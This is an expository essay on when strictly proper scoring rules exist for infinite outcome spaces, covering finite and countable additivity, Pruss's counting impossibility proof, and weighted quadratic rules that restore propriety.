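# Strictly proper scoring rules on infinite outcome spaces: when they exist, and what that means for honest AI forecasts

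## What a scoring rule does, and what changes with infinitely many outcomes

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against what happened. The idea comes from meteorology, where Glenn Brier proposed a rule in 1950 that forecasters could not game, and it has since spread to economics, psychology and machine learning. Two public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, grade their users with scoring rules (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). The same formulas are also used to fit statistical models to data.

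The scoring rules of most interest are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. These rules are easy to write down when there are finitely many outcomes, but many questions have infinitely many. Tomorrow's rainfall could be any amount within a range, and the right answer to an open question put to a language model could be any of infinitely many texts. In these cases, whether a strictly proper rule exists depends on which events receive probabilities and which probabilities the forecaster may hold.

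### The basic terms

The outcome space is the set of possible outcomes, exactly one of which occurs. For tomorrow's weather, it might consist of dry, rain and snow. An event is a set of outcomes to which a forecaster assigns a probability. For example, "not dry" is the event that contains rain and snow. A report consists of the probabilities the forecaster states, which may differ from those the forecaster believes.

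A scoring rule takes a report and an outcome and returns a penalty. Some authors use rewards instead, which only flips the sign. Before the outcome is known, the forecaster can calculate a report's expected penalty by averaging its penalties over the outcomes, weighted by the forecaster's own beliefs. The regret of a report is its expected penalty minus that of the honest report.

A rule is proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, and strictly proper if every dishonest report has a higher one. Border points out in *Convexity and incentive design* that a rule that gives every report the same penalty is proper. Such a rule gives the forecaster no reason to tell the truth. Both properties also depend on the admissible class, which is the set of probabilities that the forecaster may believe and report. A rule can be strictly proper for a narrow class but not for a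 wider one.

### An example with three outcomes

Suppose a forecaster believes that tomorrow will be dry with probability 0.5, rainy with probability 0.3 and snowy with probability 0.2. The quadratic rule, which descends from Brier's, takes each outcome in turn, squares the gap between its reported probability and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not), and adds up the results. If the forecaster reports honestly and the day is dry, the penalty is

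(0.5 − 1)² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

The same sum gives 0.78 for rain and 0.98 for snow. The expected penalty for forecasting honestly is therefore 0.5 × 0.38 + 0.3 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.62.

If the forecaster exaggerates and reports 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.06 on a dry day but rises to 1.46 on a rainy or snowy day. The expected penalty is then 0.76, and the regret is 0.14. Under the quadratic rule, the regret always equals the sum of the squared differences between report and belief, which here is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1². It is zero only when the report matches the belief, so the rule is strictly proper.

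A simpler rule might seem to do the same job. The linear rule charges 1 minus the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. For the same forecaster it produces very different incentives:

| Report (dry, rain, snow) | Expected quadratic penalty | Expected linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (honest) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

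Under the linear rule, the more the forecaster exaggerates, the better the expected result, and the best report of all claims certainty of a dry day. Brehmer and Gneiting (2019), in *Properization*, discuss the yes-or-no version of this rule, which machine learning researchers know as the mean absolute error. There the best report is always 0 or 1, depending only on which side of one half the belief falls. (The quadratic rule is not the only alternative. The logarithmic and spherical rules are strictly proper too, and a later section compares all three.)

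### Where proper rules come from

The quadratic and linear rules give the honest forecaster the same expected penalty, 0.62, but honesty minimizes the expected penalty only under the quadratic rule. The reason is geometric and easiest to see with a single yes-or-no event, such as rain.

Let H(p) be the expected penalty of an honest forecaster who believes that rain has probability p. For Brier's rule, whose penalty here is the squared error on that one event, H(p) = p(1 − p). Its graph is a dome, zero at both ends and highest at one half. If the report is fixed at 0.7 and the belief varies, the expected penalty is an average of 0.49 (the penalty if there is no rain) and 0.09 (the penalty if there is), weighted by the belief. Its graph is therefore a straight line from 0.49 at p = 0 to 0.09 at p = 1. The line touches the dome only where the belief is also 0.7 and lies above it everywhere else.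 A forecaster with any other belief would therefore expect a larger penalty from reporting 0.7 than from reporting honestly, and the gap between the line and the dome at that belief is the regret.

This construction also works in reverse, starting from any concave curve, meaning one that bends downwards like the dome. Each possible report p has a tangent to the curve at p. The tangent's height at 1, H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p), is the penalty if the event occurs, and its height at 0, H(p) − pH′(p), is the penalty if it does not. Here H(p) is the height of the curve at p, and H′(p) is its slope there. The philosopher Alexander Pruss gives the same pair of formulas for rewards in *A Simple Integral Representation of Single-Event Scoring Rules* (2026).

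With more outcomes the dome has more dimensions and the tangent lines become planes, but the recipe stays the same. For a report r and an outcome y,

S(r, y) = H(r) + hᵣ(y) − Σ r(z) hᵣ(z),

where S is the penalty, H is a concave function, hᵣ is the slope of H at r in the direction of each outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes z. If H has a kink at r, several tangents fit there and any of them will do. Provided that the honest expected penalty is always finite, every proper rule has this form for some concave H. The strictly proper rules are those whose H is strictly concave, meaning that the dome has no flat stretches.

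We can check the formula with the quadratic rule, whose H is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. The slope hᵣ(y) is −2r(y), so the formula gives 1 − 2r(y) + Σ r(z)², which is the sum of squared errors, expanded. Ovcharov (2015) derives the rule from its H in this way in *Proper Scoring Rules and Bregman Divergences*.

The linear rule has the same H, and so the same dome, but each of its lines cuts through the dome at the honest point. Wherever a line passes below the dome, some dishonest report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one. Brehmer and Gneiting conclude that a concave honest penalty is not enough, and that the tangent condition must also hold.

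John McCarthy published a version of this result for finitely many outcomes in 1956, without a proof according to Border, and Leonard Savage gave a simpler account in 1971. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) extended the characterisation to general outcome spaces. It remained incomplete for rules with infinite penalties, such as the logarithmic rule when something happens that the forecaster had called impossible. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (Waggoner, 2021) completed it for finitely many outcomes by showing that every concave function on the set of probabilities yields a proper rule, and that the strictly concave ones yield exactly the strictly proper rules.

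The formula still holds for infinite outcome spaces, with an integral in place of the sum, but a strictly proper rule is no longer guaranteed to exist. The theorem only describes the form such a rule would take. Constructing one requires a strictly concave function that is finite and has a suitable tangent at every admissible probability.

### Honest, calibrated and accurate

Strict propriety concerns honesty, meaning that the report matches the belief. Honesty is easily confused with two other virtues of a forecast.

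A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of a forecast for Seattle's maximum temperature on July 4 that reproduces the historical record for that date. It is calibrated by construction, but often too vague to be very useful. A forecaster who had better information but reported the historical record anyway would be calibrated but dishonest. Honesty does not guarantee calibration either, since someone can sincerely feel 90 percent sure and be right 60 percent of the time.

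The penalty measures accuracy, which is how close a forecast is to what happened. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days. A forecaster who says 30 percent every day has an average Brier penalty of 0.21. Another forecaster, with better data, says 60 percent on half the days and 0 on the rest, and it rains with those frequencies. Both are calibrated, but the second forecaster's average penalty is only 0.12. So a strictly proper rule favours better information over the long run. It cannot supply that information, though, and a forecaster with a foolish belief still expects the lowest penalty from reporting it honestly.

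All of this assumes that the reporter cares only about minimising the expected penalty. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, November 2026) gives the example of an analyst who is 75 percent sure that a project will succeed and is paid by a quadratic rule. Reporting 75 percent pays 81.25 on average, while reporting 50 percent pays 75 for certain, so a sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers to misreport.

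### Lists, continua and larger spaces

Infinite outcome spaces come in different sizes, and the size affects which rules can exist.

The smallest infinite outcome spaces are those whose outcomes can be put in an endless list. The whole numbers are one example. The set of all texts is another, because sorting texts by length, and alphabetically within each length, gives every text a place on the list. A question such as "How many people will attend?" has this kind of outcome space if nobody sets an upper limit, and so does a question whose answer is a sentence.

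The possible values of a temperature, price or duration form a continuum. Georg Cantor proved that no list, even an infinite one, can contain every point of a continuum. A forecaster of tomorrow's temperature typically gives probability zero to each exact value, so all the information in the forecast is in the probabilities of ranges.

Some outcome spaces are larger still. Waghmare and Ziegel point to rules for forecasts of whole curves, trajectories, and scattered points. There are no more continuous curves than there are points on a line, but there are strictly more curves if each can take an unrelated value at every instant.

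### A fair lottery over all whole numbers

With infinitely many outcomes, we must also decide which kind of additivity to require of probabilities. Everyone agrees that a probability should be finitely additive, meaning that the chance that one of finitely many mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their chances. A probability is countably additive if the same rule also holds for every infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events. The two properties are equivalent when there are only finitely many outcomes.

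The standard example is a lottery with one ticket for every positive whole number, in which every ticket has the same chance of winning. With 90 tickets, each would have a chance of 1/90. *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery* (Bartha, 2004) explains that with infinitely many tickets, no value satisfies countable additivity. If each ticket has chance 0, the chances add up to 0, but they must add up to 1 because some ticket is certain to win. If each has the same positive chance, the total grows without limit. At one in a million per ticket, the chances of the first two million tickets add up to 2.

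The fair lottery is possible under finite additivity. Each ticket has probability 0, and so does every finite set of tickets, while the full set has probability 1. This is consistent because no finite set contains every ticket.

A countably additive probability over the whole numbers has to be lopsided. Ticket 1 might have a chance of 1/2, ticket 2 a chance of 1/4, and so on, so that the first ten tickets hold more than 99.9 percent of the probability. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian probabilist who devised the example, thought it strange that a formal axiom should force people to concentrate their belief on some finite set of tickets whether or not they had a reason to, so he gave up countable additivity.

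The usual reply is a betting argument. Someone who gives every ticket a probability of 0 should consider it fair to promise, for free, to pay a dollar if ticket 1 wins, and to make the same promise for every other ticket. One ticket must win, so this person is certain to lose a dollar. Bartha accepts the argument but responds that a person can regard any two tickets as equally likely without having a probability for either one alone, in which case countable additivity doesn't apply. There is also a mathematical argument for countable additivity, which is that it underlies the "with probability one" theorems, such as the strong law of large numbers. According to *Beyond Finite Additivity*, though, de Finetti held that finite additivity supports strong enough versions of these theorems.

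John Norton takes a more radical view in *Infinite Lottery Machines*, that a lottery without favourites rules out even finite additivity. One argument for this uses renumbering. If no ticket is favoured, renumbering the tickets should leave the chances unchanged, and a suitable renumbering turns the even numbers into the multiples of four. By similar renumberings, the evens, the odds, the multiples of four and the remaining evens should all have the same chance. The evens and odds must then have 1/2 each. But the multiples of four and the remaining evens would also have 1/2 each, which gives the evens a total of 1 rather than 1/2. Anyone who wants a finitely additive fair lottery therefore has to deny that renumbering always leaves the chances unchanged. That is a real drawback, but it does not make the lottery incoherent, and the designer of a scoring rule still has to decide whether to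 include beliefs of this kind in the admissible class.

### Why someone must fix the events first

With three outcomes there are eight events, and the probabilities of the three outcomes determine the probabilities of all eight. But in the fair lottery, knowing that every ticket has probability 0 doesn't determine the probability that an even number wins. A report must therefore give the probabilities of events directly, and someone has to decide which events it covers.

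That decision affects what strict propriety means, because the definition compares the honest report with every different report, and whether two reports differ depends on which sets count as events. Suppose two forecasters agree about every finite set of tickets but disagree about the even numbers. Their reports are the same if only finite sets and their complements count as events, but differ if the set of even numbers counts too. In that case, under a strictly proper rule, each forecaster must expect a better score from their own report than from the other's.

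The expected penalty also depends on which events have probabilities. To average a penalty over infinitely many outcomes, a forecaster needs probabilities for events such as "the penalty will be below 0.5". If the forecaster's belief assigns no probability to such an event, the average may be undefined. Gneiting and Raftery therefore begin by fixing a sigma-algebra, a collection of events that also contains the complement of each event and the union of any infinite sequence of them. Philosophers often use less restricted collections. Kelley (2022), in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, starts from an opinion set, which can be any collection of propositions a person has beliefs about. The beliefs are coherent if they can be extended to a finitely additive probability on an algebra, a collection closed under complements and finite unions.

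We cannot simply allow every event that has a natural probability. For the lottery, the natural probability is asymptotic density, which is the limit, as n grows, of the share of tickets up to n that belong to a set. The even numbers get 1/2, as they should. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* describes sets for which the share has no limit. One is the set of numbers with an odd number of digits, whose share swings between about 9 percent at one power of ten and about 91 percent at the next. Worse, two sets can each have a density while their overlap has none, so the sets with a density do not even form an algebra.

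Finite additivity allows such gaps to be filled in different ways. For a fair lottery, one forecaster can give the odd-digit numbers a probability of about 9 percent, and another can give them about 91 percent. The quadratic formula, applied ticket by ticket, gives both forecasters a penalty of 1 whichever ticket wins, because both gave that ticket probability 0. Adding a squared-error term for the odd-digit event would separate these two reports. But Pruss (2021) proved, assuming the axiom of choice, that no rule on an infinite outcome space is strictly proper if every set of outcomes counts as an event and every finitely additive probability is admissible.

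## Testing whether any rule can exist: the counting argument

Pruss's proof compares the number of possible reports with the number of ways to assign penalties to outcomes. On an infinite outcome space, there are more reports. Any scoring rule must therefore give some pairs of different reports the same penalty in every outcome, and a forecaster who believes one report in such a pair would be penalized no more for stating the other. The proof assumes nothing about the rule's formula, so changing the formula cannot avoid this problem.

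The question came from Michael Nielsen, a philosopher at the University of Sydney. He had already told Pruss that no strictly proper rule exists under some additional assumptions about the rule. Pruss's argument does not need those assumptions.

### Comparing infinite sizes

Two sets have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. By this standard there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because we can pair each n with 2n.

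However, a set always has more subsets than members. A set with three members has eight subsets, and a set with k members has 2^k, because each member is either in a given subset or not. Mathematicians also write 2^k for the number of subsets when k is infinite.

Cantor proved that 2^k, the number of subsets of a set with k members, is larger than k even when k is infinite. Suppose we assign a subset to each member of the set. Let D be the set of all members that do not belong to their assigned subset. D contains a member x exactly when x's assigned subset does not, so D differs from every assigned subset. Every assignment therefore misses at least one subset. Applying the same argument to the collection of subsets shows that 2^(2^k) is larger than 2^k.

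### Reports that are certain about everything

The proof needs only the most extreme reports, which give every event a probability of 0 or 1. With three outcomes there are three such reports, each certain of one outcome. An infinite outcome space also allows extreme reports that are not certain of any single outcome. In the lottery over all whole numbers, a forecaster could give probability 0 to every finite set of tickets and either 0 or 1 to every infinite set. This forecaster might be sure that the winning number is even and that it is not prime.

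Such a report obeys finite additivity as long as the events it gives probability 1 form an ultrafilter. This means that the collection includes the full outcome space but not the empty set. It also includes any event that contains one of its members, the overlap of any two members, and, for every event, either that event or its complement. An ultrafilter is free if it includes no finite set. Forethought's *Evaluating the Infinite* describes a free ultrafilter as a way of designating some sets as "large", so that for every set either it or its complement is large.

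Nobody has written down a free ultrafilter on the whole numbers. The Axiom of Choice implies that such ultrafilters exist. It states that for any family of non-empty sets, some function picks one member from each, even if no one can describe the picks.

### Counting the reports

On an infinite outcome space of size k, there are 2^(2^k) reports of this 0-or-1 kind. An example shows where so many come from.

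Suppose the outcome is a polynomial with rational coefficients, such as x² − 2. We can write each of these polynomials as text and put the texts in a list, so this outcome space is the same size as the whole numbers. Each real number r gives an event, which is that the polynomial is positive at r. For example, x² − 2 is positive at 2 but not at 1. If we pick finitely many real numbers and choose at which of them the polynomial should be positive, some polynomial with rational coefficients is positive at exactly those and not at the others we picked. For instance, one such polynomial is positive at 1 and π but not at 2.

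A forecaster can therefore decide separately for each real number r whether to be certain that the polynomial is positive at r or certain that it isn't. No finite set of these decisions conflicts, so by the Axiom of Choice, each complete set of decisions extends to a 0-or-1 report on all events. There are 2^k real numbers, as many as there are sets of whole numbers. With two options for each real number, there are 2^(2^k) complete sets of decisions, and no two of them lead to the same report. There can't be more reports than this, because a 0-or-1 report assigns one of two values to each of the 2^k events. A general theorem gives the same count for every infinite outcome space.

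### Counting the penalties

For a given report, a scoring rule fixes one penalty for each outcome. We can call this full list of penalties the report's schedule.

A penalty is a real number or infinity, so an endless string of 0s and 1s can encode it. If the outcomes are the whole numbers, a schedule is a table with one row per outcome and one such string in each row. Reading the table diagonal by diagonal turns it into a single endless string, so there are only as many schedules as there are such strings, which is 2^k, where k is the number of outcomes. Larger outcome spaces also have 2^k schedules, because an endless string for each of k outcomes still makes only k digits in total.

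There are 2^(2^k) reports but only 2^k schedules, so at least two reports must have the same schedule. In fact, more than 2^k reports must have the same schedule. If each schedule belonged to at most 2^k reports, there would be at most 2^k × 2^k reports in total, which is just 2^k when k is infinite.

Suppose two different 0-or-1 reports, p and q, have the same schedule. Because they use only 0 and 1, there is some event to which one assigns probability 1 and the other assigns 0. Pruss calls such reports orthogonal and notes that they disagree as much as possible. If a forecaster believes p, the expected penalty for either report is the average of the same schedule, weighted by p. The dishonest report, q, therefore has zero regret, so the rule is not strictly proper.

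### What the proof needs

The proof relies on four assumptions, and dropping any one of them can break it.

The first is that every set of outcomes counts as an event. Suppose only finite sets and their complements count in the lottery. Then there is one 0-or-1 report for each ticket, plus one that gives probability 0 to every finite set, and a rule has more than enough schedules for all of them. Kelley (2023), in *A Contextual Accuracy Dominance Argument for Probabilism*, knew of no general answer for collections with uncountably many events but not every subset.

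The second is that the admissible class contains every finitely additive probability. If we admit only countably additive ones, the probabilities of the individual tickets determine the probability of every set of tickets, and the only 0-or-1 reports left are those that assign probability 1 to a particular ticket.

The third assumption is that penalties are real numbers or infinities. The fourth is the Axiom of Choice. Without it, as Pruss points out, there might be no free ultrafilters, and then there would be only one 0-or-1 report per outcome.

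The proof does not assume that the rule is continuous, meaning that small changes to a report make only small changes to its penalties, or that the penalties stay below some limit. The proof therefore rules out discontinuous and unbounded strictly proper rules too. It also applies to rules that are not proper.

### Countable additivity is not always enough

Pruss suggested two responses to the theorem. One is to become a little suspicious of arguments that scoring rules must be strictly proper, even for finite outcome spaces. The other is to require countable additivity when the outcome space is infinite, which works for the whole numbers but not for every infinite space.

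The counterexample, which Pruss (2023) revisits, involves one coin toss for every point of a continuum, such as every instant of an hour. An outcome is a complete record of which coins landed heads. We build events from statements about single coins, such as "the coin at noon lands heads", by taking complements and unions of infinite sequences of events. Because each statement involves one coin and each step combines at most a sequence of events, every event depends on at most countably many coins, meaning coins that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The continuum has too many coins to number this way.

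The same limitation applies to the penalties, because a statement such as "the penalty will be below 0.5" has to be an event and so depends only on a list of coins. The statements of this form with rational thresholds determine the penalty completely, and there are only as many of them as there are whole numbers. Their lists therefore combine into a single list, and the whole schedule depends only on the coins in it.

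Let C be the size of the continuum. There are C ways to choose a list of coins and C usable schedules for each list, so there are C schedules in total. But there are 2^C possible records, and each has a report that gives probability 1 to every coin result in it. Two of these reports must therefore share a schedule, even though they contradict each other about at least one coin. The reports are all countably additive, and the argument uses no free ultrafilters. The problem remains even if single records count as events.

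The table compares this case with the earlier ones. A strictly proper rule needs at least as many schedules as there are reports.

| Setting | 0-or-1 reports | Usable schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes | 3 | C |
| Whole numbers, countably additive probabilities | As many as the whole numbers | C |
| Whole numbers, all finitely additive probabilities | 2^C | C |
| One coin per instant, countably additive probabilities | 2^C | C |

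Few real forecasts look like the last row. A strictly proper rule exists when the forecast covers only a list of coins. Forecasts of continuous curves, such as a day's temperature, are much closer to the list of coins, because a continuous curve's values at rational times determine all its other values.

### Penalties that are not real numbers

If the problem is a shortage of penalties, an obvious remedy is to use a richer kind of penalty. Pruss has proposed two.

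The first replaces the single number with a net, which here means a separate penalty for each finite collection of events. In a simple version, the penalty for a collection is the quadratic one, applied to the events in it. If a forecaster believes p and reports q, the regret for a collection G is then

Σ (p(A) − q(A))², summed over the events A in G.

This is positive once G includes an event on which p and q differ, and it stays positive as we add more events. If we count one net as smaller than another when it is smaller for every collection containing some fixed starting collection, then the honest report has a strictly smaller expected penalty than any other. This holds on every infinite outcome space, for both finitely and countably additive probabilities.

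However, some nets cannot be compared. One dishonest report may be closer to the belief on some events and another closer on others, so which one scores better keeps changing as the collection of events grows. A net also cannot serve as a payment or a training signal, because both have to be single numbers. Getting a single number requires stopping at a finite collection, and the resulting rule is strictly proper only for the events in that collection. When Pruss proposed nets in 2022, it was unknown whether they could support an argument that beliefs should be coherent.

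The second proposal uses hyperreal numbers, which add infinitely large and infinitely small quantities to the real numbers. Pruss (2021), in *Truth directed scoring rules on an infinite space*, sketched a construction that uses an ultrafilter to combine all the quadratic penalties for finite collections into one hyperreal number, so that any two penalties can be compared. The resulting rule is truth-directed, meaning that a report scores better if some of its probabilities move closer to the truth and none move away. Pruss proved in the same post that no rule with ordinary penalties is truth-directed on an infinite space if it must score every report, including incoherent ones.

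Truth-directedness differs from strict propriety. Pruss acknowledges that hyperreal penalties on an infinite space have no straightforward expected value, so propriety has no straightforward definition either. The philosopher Snow Zhang pointed out to Pruss that the most common hyperreal system has no more members than the real numbers, so the construction needs a larger, specially built system. Forethought notes that each free ultrafilter in some sense defines a different version of the hyperreals. Which of two reports scores better may therefore depend on a choice of ultrafilter that nobody can specify explicitly.

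For the coin tosses, Pruss showed that strict propriety still fails if the penalties come from a larger number system, as long as every two values in it are comparable. This holds even for the surreal numbers, which outnumber the members of any set. For each record, there is a report that gives it probability 1. The outcomes in which that report gets the same penalty as it would if the record were true must form an event, so whether an outcome is among them depends on a list of coins. There are 2^C records but only C lists, so more than C records share the same list. The coins in a list can land in only C ways, so two of these records, A and B, agree on every coin in their list. The report that gives A probability 1 therefore gets the same penalty whether A or B is true, and so does the report that gives B probability 1. One of these two penalties is at least as low as the other. If it is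 the penalty for A's report, a forecaster who is certain of B does no worse by switching to that report, and if it is the penalty for B's report, the same is true of a forecaster who is certain of A. Either way, the rule isn't strictly proper.

Adding more values does not help, because the obstacle is the limited supply of events. Nets avoid this obstacle because each penalty in a net concerns only finitely many events. Kelley also mentions the possibility of dropping values and only ranking reports by accuracy, but Zhang has proved general impossibility results for such rankings too.

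### How much the theorem matters

The original theorem matters little for grading actual forecasts. A sensible rule can easily distinguish between reports that are certain of different outcomes, so its ties will involve merely finitely additive reports, and there are strong reasons to think that nobody will ever submit one that assigns a probability to every subset.

Lauwers (2010), in *Purely finitely additive measures are non-constructible objects*, proved that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot establish that such probabilities exist without the Axiom of Choice. Any finitely additive probability that covers every set of whole numbers and gives each number probability 0 can be used to construct a "non-Ramsey set", whose existence is known to be unprovable without the Axiom. The result also applies to de Finetti's fair lottery if every set of tickets counts as an event.

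*Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (Lopez-Wild, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about machines. It models a reasoner as a computer with unlimited time and memory, and proves that on a broad class of spaces any probability the reasoner can compute is countably additive. The lottery shows why we should expect this. Suppose a program has to estimate the probability that the winning ticket is in a certain set, but can only check whether individual numbers belong to the set, and must answer after finitely many checks. If every check comes back positive, the set might contain all the tickets, which would make the probability 1, or only the tickets checked so far, which in a fair lottery would make it 0. The program can't distinguish these cases, so it can't get both right.

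Practical forecasters have an even simpler reason not to worry. Any report from a person or a language model must fit in a finite text or program, and we can list all of those. So the reports anyone could state do not outnumber the schedules, and a strictly proper rule exists for any admissible class that we can list.

Lopez-Wild goes further and argues that countable additivity is the right norm for limited reasoners, since it makes little sense to hold them to a standard they cannot meet. Not everyone accepts that step, and he discusses the philosopher Jennifer Carr, who defends studying what a perfectly rational believer with unlimited computing power would believe. For such a believer, it is no objection to a belief that it can't be computed, and the theorem applies in full.

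The theorem is a serious problem in this more theoretical setting. Philosophers have argued that beliefs should be coherent because incoherent ones are needlessly inaccurate, and the standard versions of the argument assume that any legitimate measure of inaccuracy is strictly proper. Nielsen (2022), in *Accuracy and Probabilism in Infinite Domains*, calls insisting on this assumption a "non-starter" in infinite cases. The arguments would remain valid, but only vacuously, because no measure would satisfy the assumption. Their defenders can't easily dismiss infinite cases as unimportant, since scientists use probabilities over infinitely many events all the time. De Finetti's betting argument for coherence doesn't have this gap.

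The theorem also weakens a common defence of strict propriety, which holds that a rational person must expect their own beliefs to be the most accurate, because otherwise they would have reason to switch. Nielsen replies that a person has reason to switch only if they expect other beliefs to do better, not if they expect a tie. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Ben Levinstein have tried to derive strict propriety from the weaker condition that no other beliefs are expected to do better, plus further assumptions, but their argument covers only finitely many events. A straightforward extension to infinite cases would show only that the assumptions contradict one another.

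Nielsen's solution is a weaker requirement called quasi-strict propriety. An honest and coherent forecaster must expect a lower penalty than any incoherent report would get, but may expect the same penalty as other coherent reports would get. With some further conditions, this is enough for an argument against incoherence, but not enough to reward honesty. For example, Nielsen notes that a rule qualifies if it gives a penalty of 0 to every coherent report and 1 to every incoherent one. Under that rule, a forecaster who is certain of rain can report certainty of a dry day and still receive a penalty of 0.

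## Restoring a strictly proper rule: limit the probabilities or limit the questions

The quadratic rule can cover an infinite list of events if each event has a weight and the weights have a finite sum. This weighted rule is strictly proper in two cases. In the first, all admissible beliefs are countably additive, and the probabilities of the listed events determine those of all other events. In the second, beliefs need only be finitely additive, but forecasters report probabilities only for the listed events.

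### A quadratic rule with shrinking weights

Let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on be a list of events, and give Aₙ the weight wₙ = 1/2ⁿ, so that the weights add up to 1. The penalty for a report r in outcome y is

S(r, y) = Σ wₙ (r(Aₙ) − Aₙ(y))²,

where Aₙ(y) is 1 if Aₙ occurs in outcome y and 0 if it does not, and the sum runs over the whole list. No squared error exceeds 1, so the penalty never exceeds 1 either. With equal weights it could be infinite.

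Suppose a forecaster believes p and reports r. On a single event A, the regret is (p(A) − r(A))². If we can add up the expected penalties event by event, the total regret is

Σ wₙ (p(Aₙ) − r(Aₙ))².

Every weight is positive, so the regret is zero only if r matches p on every listed event. To complete the proof, we have to justify the summation and check whether two different reports can agree on the whole list.

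### Countably additive beliefs

For countably additive beliefs, the adding up follows from the standard theorem that the expected value of an infinite sum of non-negative quantities is the sum of their expected values.

To ensure that two different reports can't agree on the whole list, the list has to generate the other events, meaning that we can reach every event from the listed ones by repeatedly taking complements and unions of sequences. A collection of events is countably generated if some countable list generates it.

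The probabilities of the events in a generating list may not determine the probabilities of all other events. With two coin tosses, "the first coin lands heads" and "the second coin lands heads" generate all the events. But a forecaster who gives each probability 1/2 might think that the coins are independent or that they always match. We therefore extend the list with every event we can build from it in finitely many steps, such as "both coins land heads". The extended list is still countable, because each new event has a finite description in terms of the old ones.

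Suppose that p and r agree on the extended list, and take a growing sequence of events on which they agree. By countable additivity, the probability of the union is the limit of the events' probabilities, so p and r also agree on the union. For the same reason, they agree on the intersection of any shrinking sequence of such events. The monotone class theorem then implies that they agree on every event the list generates. So p and r are the same report, and the rule is strictly proper.

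This covers most practical cases. For whole numbers, we can list the events "the number is n". For a temperature, we can list "the temperature is at most q" for every rational q, since subtraction then gives the probabilities of ranges. For a continuous curve, we can list "the value at time t is at most q" for all rational t and q, along with finite combinations of these events. The example with one coin toss for every instant is not countably generated, because the events in any list depend on only countably many of the coins.

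Countable generation is sufficient for a strictly proper rule to exist, but not necessary. For example, the outcome could be a point on a line, with the countable sets of points and their complements as the only events. No countable list generates these events, but the probabilities of single points determine the probabilities of all of them, and the ordinary quadratic rule, applied point by point, is strictly proper.

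### Finitely additive beliefs

Without countable additivity, the theorem about infinite sums fails. In the fair lottery over all whole numbers, a prize of 1 that pays out only if ticket n wins has an expected value of 0 for every n. But someone who holds all of these prizes is certain to receive 1, so the expected value of the sum is 1 while the sum of the expected values is 0.

The shrinking weights prevent this. If we count only the first N events, the part of the penalty we leave out is at most 1/2ᴺ, whatever the outcome. With finitely additive probabilities, if two penalties never differ by more than a certain amount, neither do their expected values. The expected value of the full penalty is therefore within 1/2ᴺ of the sum of the first N expected penalties. This holds for every N, so the expected value of the full penalty equals the infinite sum of the expected penalties.

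Mathematicians call this uniform convergence, because a single bound on the error applies to all outcomes. The sum of the prizes does not converge uniformly, because the total of the first N prizes is still 0 whenever the winning number is above N.

The regret formula therefore holds for finitely additive beliefs too. If a report consists only of the probabilities of the listed events, two different reports differ on at least one of them, so the rule is strictly proper. Each squared error equals r(Aₙ)² + (1 − 2r(Aₙ)) Aₙ(y), so the expected penalty depends only on the forecaster's probabilities for the listed events. The forecaster doesn't need a probability for events such as "the penalty will be below 0.5".

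A rule with unbounded penalties can leave a forecaster with no best report. *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) gives an example for the logarithmic rule that we can adapt to the fair lottery. Suppose a forecaster has to state the expected value of 1/n, where n is the winning number. The honest report is 0 because, for any positive number, the forecaster is certain that 1/n will be smaller. But 1/n is never exactly 0, so the logarithmic penalty for reporting 0 is infinite whichever ticket wins. A small positive report has a finite expected penalty, but a smaller positive report always has a lower one, so no report is best.

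### The fair lottery under the weighted rule

Let the listed events be "the number is n", with weights 1/2ⁿ. Someone who believes the lottery is fair honestly reports probability 0 for every number. If number m wins, the penalty is 1/2ᵐ. For any positive amount, only finitely many numbers give a penalty larger than that, and together they have probability 0. The expected penalty for this honest report is therefore 0.

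Suppose the same person instead reports the geometric distribution, which gives number n a probability of 1/2ⁿ. The regret is the sum of 1/2ⁿ × (1/2ⁿ)², or 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + ..., which is 1/7, so the expected penalty is about 0.143.

| Winning number | Penalty for reporting all zeros | Penalty for the geometric report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.268 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.237 |
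| 10 | 0.001 | 0.144 |

The geometric report does better only if ticket 1 wins, and someone who believes the lottery is fair gives that a probability of 0. Someone who believes the geometric distribution has the opposite incentive, expecting a penalty of 4/21, or about 0.19, for reporting it honestly and 1/3 for reporting all zeros. The regret is again 1/7.

### Pairs of beliefs that no list separates

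The weights do not help distinguish beliefs that differ only on infinite sets. Someone who believes in a fair lottery over the even numbers and someone who believes in one over the odd numbers both report all zeros, so they receive the same penalty.

We can separate the even and odd lotteries by adding the event "the number is even" with a weight of 1/2 and halving all the other weights. Someone who believes in the even lottery but reports the odd one then has a regret of 1/2.

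Other pairs remain, though. Suppose we also list "the number is a multiple of k" for every k. Each k divides all but finitely many of the factorials 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on, so a fair lottery over the factorials in odd positions (1, 6, 120, ...) gives each of these statements a probability of 1. So does a fair lottery over those in even positions (2, 24, 720, ...). The two lotteries agree on the whole list, although they have no numbers in common.

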